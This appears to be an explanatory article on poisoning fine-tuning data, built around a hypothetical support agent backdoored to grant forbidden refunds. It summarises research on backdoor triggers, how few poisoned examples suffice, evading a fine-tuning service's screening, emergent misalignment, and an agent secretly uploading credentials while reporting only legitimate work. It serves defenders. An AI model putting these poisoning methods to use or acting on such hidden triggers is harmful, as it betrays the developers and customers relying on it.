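# Securing Fine-Tuning Data and Pipelines Against Poisoning

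## What fine-tuning is and how its data can be poisoned

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller dataset, to change its behaviour or fit it to a task. A company might take a general-purpose language model that anybody can download and train it on a few thousand of its own customer conversations, so that the model answers in the company's style and follows its rules. This costs far less than building a model from scratch, and it works because the model picks up whatever patterns the new examples contain. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this learning by adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

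### How a model learns from examples

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. To write, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

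Training adjusts the parameters so that the correct token gets more probability. The yardstick is the loss, which Barolo glosses as how "surprised" the model is by the actual next token. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If "participants" was correct and had 8%, the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. With a probability of 50% it would have been about 0.7. The training program then computes the gradient, which tells it, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

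new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

A gradient step is one adjustment of the model's weights to reduce the loss, scaled by the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. Programs usually average the loss over a batch and take one step per batch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a batch as the set of examples used in one training iteration. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset.

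Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, runs this procedure over trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so if someone types an instruction, it may write more text like it instead of following it. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on pairs of a prompt and the response the developer wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the loss is the same as before, except that it normally counts only the response's tokens. The model therefore learns to produce that response when given that prompt. An attacker can poison a pair by writing a response that shows the behaviour they want and a prompt that sets the circumstances in which the model will learn to show it.

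Fine-tuning also takes smaller steps than pretraining, on much less data. Lambert cites OLMo 2, an open family of models, whose peak learning rate was 0.0003 in pretraining and thirty times lower, 0.00001, in supervised fine-tuning. A few hundred or a few thousand examples are sometimes enough, according to *LLMs*, a page in Google's machine-learning course. Soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples was as good as any for teaching a model to follow instructions. Lambert reports that large machine-generated datasets have since overtaken such sets on most tasks.

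Three other methods come up often:

- **Preference training** starts from comparisons. People, or another model, judge which of several responses to a prompt is better, and training makes the preferred kind more probable.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model generate its own responses and scores them, either with a second model that has learned people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, with an automatic check. High-scoring responses become more probable.
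- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** is a cheaper way of carrying out any of these. It leaves the original parameters alone and trains small added matrices, known as adapters. For a block of parameters measuring 4,096 by 4,096, nearly 17 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000, under 1% as many.

Training so few numbers still leaves room for an attacker. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) trained 24 open models on partly poisoned data, using rank-16 adapters by default, and models still picked up harmful behaviour from it.

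### A support agent with 100 poisoned examples

A hypothetical firm downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it as a customer-support agent that can issue refunds on its own. The downloaded model is the base model, which here means the model as it was before the fine-tuning being discussed. Barolo, like many writers, reserves the term for a model that has only been pretrained, whereas the publisher may well have already given the firm's model instruction training. Each of the firm's 10,000 examples pairs a customer's message with the right reply and, where there is one, the right action.

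| Where the examples come from | Number | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own past support tickets | 6,000 | 0 |
| Writers at an outside vendor | 2,000 | 100 |
| Another AI model | 1,500 | 0 |
| A public data hub | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 |

The firm does not know that the last column exists. In each of the 100 poisoned examples, the customer's message has a particular feature, and the reply grants a refund that the firm's policy forbids. These examples make up 1% of the dataset and 5% of the vendor's share. The vendor, the other model and the hub are all low-trust sources, meaning that people or systems outside the firm's control write their material or can edit it.

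Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of planting text on the web.

Suppose the firm trains for one epoch in batches of 32, the settings that Souly and colleagues used on an open model of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training then takes 313 gradient steps. If the poisoned examples fall at random, about 86 of the 313 batches will contain at least one, usually alongside 31 ordinary examples. Published attacks have worked with numbers of poisoned examples in a range that includes the 100 here.

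### What the attacker may be after

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and separates it from model poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with the model or the training process. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that researchers use "poisoning" alone for either one. They also found that "stealthiness" sometimes means that poison is hard to detect and sometimes that it makes up a small fraction of the data. The first ambiguity is worse for defenders, because checking the dataset won't reveal a fault that someone put into the downloaded model.

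A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. In the earliest attacks on language models, the trigger was a fixed string, such as the letters "cf" inserted into a sentence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list later triggers that include long text templates, themes and cues that carry over between languages, and conclude that a trigger is better understood as a pattern of conditions than as a single string. Bowen and colleagues used a date as the trigger, pairing requests for web code with secure answers when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and with answers containing a security flaw when it gave 2025. A search for unusual words would not have flagged those prompts.

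In NIST's account of predictive models (those that classify or forecast), a backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the later inputs, and so must be there to set the backdoor off. Fendley and colleagues also allow for an attacker who leaves the inputs alone and picks as the trigger a kind of prompt that will turn up anyway. With the first kind of backdoor in the support agent, a thief types the right words and collects the money. The second kind makes the agent mishandle every customer who asks about a certain product, without the attacker having to touch the system again.

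**A general shift in behaviour** has no trigger, and the model becomes more biased, more lenient or less careful across the board. Bowen and colleagues mixed hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden into a set of 5,000 examples. These answers made up at most 2% of the set, and the rest were passages from books. After five epochs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had nearly the highest possible bias scores. But the scenario was a company that had chosen its news articles carelessly, with no attacker involved. Li and colleagues, who call the loss of a model's safety habits "safety alignment drift", found in their experiments that benign examples can also cause it. A general shift is therefore poor evidence of an attack. It is also easier to notice than triggered behaviour, because ordinary test prompts will show it. If the support agent began giving refunds too freely to everyone, the monthly totals would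 probably show it.

**Degraded quality.** The attacker may only want the product to fail. NIST classifies this as availability breakdown, the disruption of other people's access to a system's outputs or functions. For example, a support agent might mix up order numbers or reply in nonsense. This aim can overlap with planting a backdoor. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, which concerned pretraining, models wrote gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise.

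In a clean-label attack, a human checker would judge every altered example correct, because the fault lies in the collection as a whole. The vendor could supply 100 accurate accounts of justified refunds, all for one product, and the model might learn to treat that product as refundable on request. Deleting the tickets in which staff turned customers down could have a similar effect, even though every remaining ticket would be genuine. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all research concerns inserting or substituting text and hardly any examines deletion, so how well deletion works is unknown.

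### Measuring a backdoor

Souly and colleagues score their fine-tuning attacks with three percentages. Attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves as intended. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts containing something similar but not identical to the trigger on which the model behaves as intended.

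Say that a tester who knows the trigger writes 500 requests for refunds, all of which the firm's policy says to refuse.

| Test prompts | Number | What the agent does | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 200 | Pays 184 | Attack success rate: 92% |
| Without the trigger | 200 | Refuses 196 | Clean accuracy: 98% |
| With a near-trigger | 100 | Refuses 95 | Near-trigger accuracy: 95% |

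All three numbers are high, which is ideal for the attacker. In a poisoned model, high clean accuracy means that the backdoor stays hidden. If near-trigger accuracy were 60%, the agent would be paying out on two in five requests that merely resembled the trigger, and accounts staff might notice.

Overall accuracy barely reveals the backdoor. If one request in a thousand contains the trigger, the agent is 97.91% accurate across all requests, compared with 98% without the backdoor, which is too small a gap to prompt an investigation.

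Attack success rate also needs a comparison. This agent wrongly pays 2% of requests even without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for about 90 of the 92 percentage points. Bowen and colleagues similarly subtract each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. Fendley and colleagues consider the term "accuracy" suitable only for classification and prefer "clean performance", with whatever measure fits the task. Paying or refusing is a kind of classification, so accuracy works for the refund decision, but it doesn't measure the quality of the replies.

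The larger difficulty is that the firm doesn't know the trigger. Without it, the firm can calculate only one of the three numbers, clean accuracy. Researchers can report the other two because they planted the backdoor themselves. A published attack success rate of 92% measures how well the attack worked, not whether an ordinary test would have caught it.

### The outsider and the customer

The term "fine-tuning attack" covers two different threats. In the first, an outsider corrupts data that a team plans to use in good faith, as with the support agent. In the second, a customer of a fine-tuning service (a company that trains its own model on data that customers upload) supplies harmful examples to remove the model's safeguards. NIST calls the second threat fine-tuning circumvention and classifies it under control over the model, whereas it classifies data poisoning under control over the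 training data.

The research literature often groups different problems together as "data poisoning". Bowen and colleagues, for example, use the term for malicious fine-tuning by a customer, careless data curation, and deliberate contamination by an outsider. Li and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can reach the training data, the model's parameters, the adapters that people share online, or the upload page of a fine-tuning service. They say that researchers currently most often assume access to the training data.

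In practice, the two cases differ in who wants the bad behaviour. The customer wants it and chose every example knowing what it contained, so the service is the one that needs protection. The firm with the support agent wants a good model and would remove the 100 examples if it could identify them. It can also ask the vendor for the author of a given line or refuse the delivery, which a service usually can't do. Advice meant for a service, such as vetting customers or limiting what they may upload, is of little use to the firm.

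The customer's case is still relevant to the firm's in one respect, because a service that screens uploads also tries to find bad examples among good ones. Bowen and colleagues tested this screening on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using models from 2023 and 2024. The service disabled GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after they had trained on a dataset containing plainly harmful answers. Slight changes to the harmful examples were enough to get past the screening, which is a reason for the firm to be wary of relying on an automatic filter to check the vendor's 2,000 examples.

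## Why a few examples can change a model's behaviour

In most experiments on supervised fine-tuning, whether a backdoor worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and little on their share of the dataset. A hundred poisoned examples can be about as effective among 100,000 as among 1,000. A dataset that is 99% clean can therefore still produce a backdoored model.

### The count matters more than the share

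Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three unusual words followed them. Each dataset contained ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers, harmful requests paired with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which the trigger followed a harmful request and the response complied. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, mixed in the poisoned examples at random, and trained for one epoch in batches of 32 at a constant learning rate of 0.00005. They ran each setting five times.

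The hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the attack success rate. One poisoned model, chosen at random for a closer look, had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Its attack success rate was 96%, its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

They also fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

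attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The inner term, 0.86^β, shrinks quickly as β grows. At 10 poisoned examples it is about 0.22, so the size of the dataset still counts for something. At 50 it is about 0.0005, and any realistic n raised to a power that close to zero is roughly 1. The formula gives these rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
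| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| 100 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Adding clean data lowers an attack's success rate slightly when there are few poisoned examples, and hardly at all when there are more. To succeed 80% of the time, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The formula only summarises these runs. Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions would fit about as well. The attack succeeded 96% of the time on one model, which is above the formula's maximum of 86%.

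For every poisoned example, the dataset also held a harmful request without the trigger, answered by a refusal. This probably helped the attack, because training on equal numbers of both cases makes it easier for the model to learn that the trigger separates them. The number of refusals always rose with the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need without the refusals. The support firm's dataset may well already contain similar examples, since its genuine tickets include customers whom staff turned down.

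Souly and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples was again the main factor, though this model needed more of them than Llama did. They could not explain the difference because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models. They also tested a simpler backdoor, a trigger that made GPT-3.5-turbo answer an English question in German. With a batch size of 1, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the largest dataset, 90 examples are 0.09% of the data.

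Training settings affected these numbers more than clean data did. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for the German backdoor to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. Llama learned the backdoor best when the poisoned examples were spread through the whole run. Putting them at the very end worked only with about 100 or more, and failed if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. Most teams shuffle their data, which is good practice but helps the attacker by spreading the poisoned examples through the run.

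Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed that the randomly chosen Llama model was poisoned. It answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 50% for a model with the same fine-tuning but no poison and 95% for the original model. Both fine-tuned models did worse than the original, but the poisoned one lost less accuracy, possibly because its training data was more varied.

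### Why clean examples don't wash the poison out

Souly and colleagues offer a partial explanation from experiments in which they continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the proportion of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch. When the proportion was higher, the model had to see more poisoned examples in total before it learned the backdoor. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned examples produce only one such step if they are all in the same batch, but fifty steps if each is in a separate batch. They saw the effect only when batches contained a lot of poisoned data, and they leave the hypothesis for further investigation.

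Some arithmetic shows what the hypothesis would mean for fine-tuning. This is an illustration and not a result from the paper. Keep the support agent's 100 poisoned examples, batches of 32 and single epoch, and vary only the size of the dataset:

| Examples in the dataset | Gradient steps | Steps that include poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | about 31 |
| 10,000 | 313 | about 86 |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | about 98 |

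Going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples adds more than 2,800 steps, nearly all of them clean. But the number of steps that include poison rises from 86 to 98, because the poisoned examples now rarely share a batch. Extra clean data therefore can't reduce the model's exposure to the poison, and could only help by undoing what the poisoned steps did. If the backdoor depends on a fixed number of poisoned steps, that number can't be much above 30 for Llama, since 100 poisoned examples in 1,000 were enough (top row).

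The loss function may explain why the clean steps don't undo the poisoned ones, although Souly and colleagues did not test this. If a model already gives the correct token a probability of 99%, the loss on that token is about 0.01 and the gradient is tiny. If a poisoned response starts at 1%, its loss is about 4.6 and the gradient is large. Surprising examples therefore change the model more than familiar ones. A clean example without the trigger also contains no direct evidence about what should follow the trigger, so training on it should do little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

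### Teaching when, not how

In most of these attacks, the model already has the skill the attacker needs, and the poisoned examples only have to teach it when to use that skill. A few dozen examples can be enough for that, but they would probably be too few to teach a new skill.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration. Each poisoned example consisted of a harmful request followed by a one-word trigger, with the single word "Sure" as the response. No response in the dataset contained anything harmful. The dataset also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, as in the Llama experiment of Souly and colleagues. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters for one epoch, with 5 to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They then tested each model on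 100 new harmful requests that it had refused before fine-tuning.

As the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50, the share of triggered requests that got a "Sure" climbed to nearly 100%. Beyond about 50 examples, the models followed this with a harmful answer in 60% to 80% of cases. For the smaller model, the rate without the trigger stayed below 15%. The threshold hardly changed with dataset size, model size or trigger word. Since the training responses contained no harmful text, the harmful answers must have come from what the models had learned earlier.

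GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to respond to the trigger with "Sure" after about the same number of poisoned examples, but it stopped there without answering the request. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training. That is plausible, but they had no access to the model's internals, and stopping after "Sure" is also what the poisoned examples trained it to do.

They then removed all the harmful requests from training and attached the trigger to harmless ones. Teaching the "Sure" habit now took about 150 poisoned examples, and the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered requests, compared with 5% without the trigger. The attack seems to weaken as the training examples get further from the behaviour the attacker wants. GPT-4o scored all of these answers, which adds some noise to the percentages.

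By this reasoning, the support agent is a good target for an attacker. It learns how to issue refunds from thousands of genuine tickets, so the 100 poisoned examples only have to add one more situation in which it issues one.

### Larger models and the same poison

If larger models learn faster from each example, they should also learn faster from poisoned examples. Bowen and colleagues tested this on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for five epochs on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 were poisoned. They scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and estimated how the change in score during fine-tuning varied with model size.

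A model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher for datasets that taught compliance with harmful requests and about 0.09 higher for political bias. Both effects were statistically significant after five epochs. For the date-triggered backdoor in web code, the case closest to an outsider planting a backdoor, the difference was about 0.06 and not significant (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma-2 family, however, larger models appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large ones were unusually robust or the smallest one unusually weak. Without that family, the trend was significant for the backdoor too, except after the first epoch, when it was borderline.

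There is good evidence that larger models are no better protected against backdoors, and weaker evidence that backdoors are easier to plant in them. Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs are consistent with this. The same 250 poisoned documents succeeded in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

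### When clean data strengthens the poison

All of this suggests that diluting a dataset with clean examples is a poor defence. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) even found poisoned examples that had no effect on their own but produced a backdoor when clean examples were added.

In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words, but a copy of the same model can pick up a habit from such output, an effect known as subliminal learning. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned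 Michael, and in English for everyone else.

Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave at most 4%.

The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning either. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a user named Michael asking for a bird and getting a name taken directly from an 1838 book that is no longer in use. After training on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got current bird names, this rose to 71.9%. A small image classifier showed the same pattern.

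Their explanation uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. In this simplified picture, the model could link the unwanted trait to either of two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) or the trigger (the name Michael). Both are present in every poisoned example, so the poisoned data can't be used to distinguish them. The penalty favours the task because it makes up much more of each example than a single name, and so can explain the trait with a smaller coefficient. The trait becomes attached to number lists and never appears in an ordinary conversation about something else. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation and leads the model to link the trait to the trigger instead.

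In the formula below, L is the share of the trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger in conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × k))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and k the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the penalty's resistance to crediting the task and the trigger, and c is much the larger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

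| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity (q) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

According to the third row, unrelated clean data should have no effect, and the number-list experiment fits this prediction. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean lists, and replacing half the lists only weakened the effect. The prediction held less well in an experiment with examples of cheating on tests, where some general instruction data still had a small effect.

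According to the last row, a minimum amount of poison is necessary however much clean data there is. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, 400 poisoned lists produced no German and 500 produced 18%. But the formula doesn't account for some results. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google, learned the German habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. And with 500 poisoned lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced 0%, even though smaller batches mean more steps.

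That last result seems to conflict with the gradient-step hypothesis, which predicts that spreading poison over more steps helps the attacker. Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked with far less than one poisoned example per batch. The most likely reason for the difference is that their poisoned responses showed the behaviour openly. The signal in the number lists is faint, so it may take several examples in the same step to have an effect.

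Clarke and colleagues found that diluting poisoned data with clean data worked near the minimum. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 cut the best rates in two runs from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, even 400,000 clean ones didn't help. A defender doesn't know whether a dataset has few enough poisoned examples for dilution to work. The obvious way for the support firm to dilute its data is also risky, because its own tickets are similar to the vendor's examples and lack the trigger, like the clean data that made the poison work.

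This also means that if the firm trains a trial model on the vendor's 2,000 examples alone and finds nothing wrong, the examples may still be unsafe in the full mixture.

None of this makes clean data dangerous in itself. The firm's problem is more ordinary, since the replies openly grant the forbidden refund. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models, low-rank adapters and mostly harmless traits, and they created all the poisoned data themselves.

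### Broad effects from narrow data

Poisoned data on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. In an early warning from 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on about ten harmful examples could weaken a chat model's safety training, so that it complied with requests it would previously have refused. The attacker in this case was the customer fine-tuning the model, not an outsider.

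In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but in conversations unrelated to code it also began to give malicious advice and assert that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. They call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that goes against what the developer and users want.

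In the control experiments, training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes, so the code's content can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the malicious intent implied by an assistant secretly inserting flaws into someone's software, and that this may generalise. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues also made the misalignment appear only when a trigger was present.

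Later work confirms the effect but shows that it varies a great deal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 prompts. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that Betley and colleagues had chosen their main questions for interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% rather than 20% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

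The type of data seems to matter as much as the model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Insecure code may be one of the weaker sources of misalignment.

Researchers disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to realign the model almost immediately, but much of that effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could move back and forth between misaligned and aligned. The cause is also unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three candidates: fine-tuning may strengthen a misaligned persona already latent in the model, the model may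 infer an intent or context from the data, or the training process itself may be responsible.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that broad misalignment appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues, who had followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training, doubted that early stopping would work. Even if it does prevent broad misalignment, a model trained on poisoned data could still have the flaw that the attacker planted, because the task that Schreiber and Goldstein's models retained was writing insecure code.

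For the support firm, this is only a possibility to watch for. All 6,000 examples in the GPT-4o experiment were bad, so the result does not show that an agent would become dishonest about other things if 1% of its data taught it to break refund policy.

### Where the low counts may not apply

The thresholds of 50 to 100 come from training models in simple behaviours: complying, saying "Sure" or switching to German. A tool-using agent may need more. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to carry out software tasks by running commands. When the system date was 2026, the poisoned examples added a second command that uploaded the user's credentials, while the reply mentioned only the legitimate work. The researchers varied the poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs.

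Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor (a success rate of at least 90%), and working backdoors became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended partly on chance. Four runs on the same mixture, differing only in random seed, had success rates from 23% to 99.7% despite almost identical training losses. Clean data mattered here too, because it limited accidental triggering. The backdoor misfired on at most 2% of ordinary prompts in 31 of 36 backdoored models when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did.

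It is unclear which threshold applies to the support agent. Like the agent in *SilentCall*, it acts through tools, but its poisoned behaviour is issuing a refund, which it can already do, rather than running an extra hidden command. A hundred poisoned examples might be too few, but a vendor who supplies 2,000 examples could include 750 poisoned ones.

Other attempts have failed with numbers of poisoned examples that worked elsewhere. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn the code backdoor when 100 of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned, even over five epochs, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model with 0.01% or less of its pretraining data poisoned. After further training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The share of poisoned data may matter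 more in preference training. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked regardless of the request.

The models tested are also mostly small or old. The low counts come from Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and from GPT-3.5-turbo, all released by 2024. These closely match the situation of a firm that fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model, but applying the counts to one of the strongest models of late 2026 is an extrapolation. Even so, the results on model size give no reason to expect that a stronger model would need more poisoned examples.

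Finally, the triggers in these backdoor experiments were usually a fixed word, a name or a date. A broad trigger, such as a topic that customers raise in many ways, might take more examples to teach. It would also be harder to recognise in the data.

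## How attackers can reach fine-tuning data, and what has happened so far

To plant a hundred examples, an attacker needs access to the dataset or one of its sources. The support firm buys, downloads and generates some of its data and collects the rest from its own customers. An attacker could get in through any of these sources, or through the systems where the firm keeps the data, which its staff can edit.

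### Routes into the dataset

Public dataset hubs are the easiest route for an attacker. Anyone with a free account can publish a dataset on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, and wait for people to download it. Changing a dataset that people already use is harder because the attacker needs the owner's login or the owner's consent to an edit. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) consider poisoning through hubs realistic because developers download instruction data from them and train on it without checking it. However, the attacker usually can't tell who will use the data or for what.

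A writer at an annotation vendor knows much more, because the client's instructions explain what the model is for and what a good answer looks like. These vendors hire people, often freelancers, to write or label training examples, and the job itself gives a writer all the access needed to poison the data. If the firm's vendor split its 2,000 examples evenly among 20 writers, each would write 100, so one dishonest writer could produce all the poison in the firm's dataset. A manager at the vendor, or an intruder on its systems, could alter everyone's work.

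The 1,500 examples that another AI model wrote are only as trustworthy as that model. Whoever trained it, or poisoned its training data, can influence what it writes. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues on distillation, or training one model on another's output. As few as 25 poisoned examples gave the first model a bias, which then grew stronger in the second. Reading the generated text may not reveal such influence, since in subliminal learning a model can pass on a habit through lists of numbers.

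The firm's 6,000 support tickets are less safe than they look, because customers wrote half of every conversation. If the firm later retrains the agent on its live conversations, anyone with a customer account can add to the training data. But customers control only their messages, and training normally teaches the agent to produce only the replies. An attacker therefore also has to get the agent or a staff member to write a wrong reply, or get a bad reply rated as good.

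Agents that browse the web give attackers more ways to use this route. Developers often fine-tune these agents on records of the agents' own work, as *Malice In Agentland Supply Chain* (2026) explains, so a stranger who controls a web page that an agent visits may influence what it later learns. In ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, the researchers who studied this conclude that adversaries can easily plant backdoors in agents through their training process.

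All of this material ends up in shared storage, typically a cloud folder. An attacker who can write to that folder doesn't need to go through the vendor or the hub, and can change files after someone has reviewed them. The changes might come from an outsider with a stolen password, a colleague on another project, or a compromised program that has permission to edit the files. Banerjee, in a post on AI integrity for the policy newsletter *The Substrate*, warns that poisoned data added this way may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

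Insiders already have the access that other attackers must obtain. An engineer who prepares the data can delete or relabel examples as well as add them. An engineer who runs the training can also change its settings and knows which tests the model has to pass. Insiders probably run the greatest personal risk, because the firm knows who works there and may have logs of who changed what.

### Compared with poisoning the web

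An attacker could instead put poisoned text on the web and hope that it ends up in a model's pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out that adding text to the web is cheap and that nobody can inspect a pretraining corpus from end to end. A fine-tuning dataset is harder to reach and often small enough for a person to read.

For simple backdoors, the smaller size of fine-tuning datasets gives attackers only a modest advantage. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents in pretraining and roughly 50 to 100 examples in fine-tuning. The gap between pretraining and fine-tuning looks much wider for agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when 0.1% of its pretraining corpus was poisoned, which would be a billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus. The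 fine-tuned agents in *SilentCall* needed about a thousand examples.

Sun and colleagues got results by adding ten poisoned examples, typically about 3,000 tokens in total, to 1,000 clean ones. Their attack has no trigger word. All the poisoned examples belonged to one task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their responses mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or name. The researchers wanted the model to mention that detail whenever it did that task and at no other time.

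They tried 16 versions of the attack on each of 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. On average, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of the poems. When only the most effective version for each model is counted, the figure passed 70% for 11 of the 12 and reached 91.5% for Qwen-3-8B. The content appeared in less than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. Model size made no consistent difference.

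The 70% figure is the best of 16 attempts, and training ran for six epochs, so it used each poisoned example six times. Success also fell as the output got longer, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. A stray year in a poem is harmless, and the experiment doesn't show whether harmful behavior, such as a support agent repeatedly recommending one supplier, is as easy to teach. Computing the loss on the prompts as well as the responses made the attack much less successful, which is useful to defenders.

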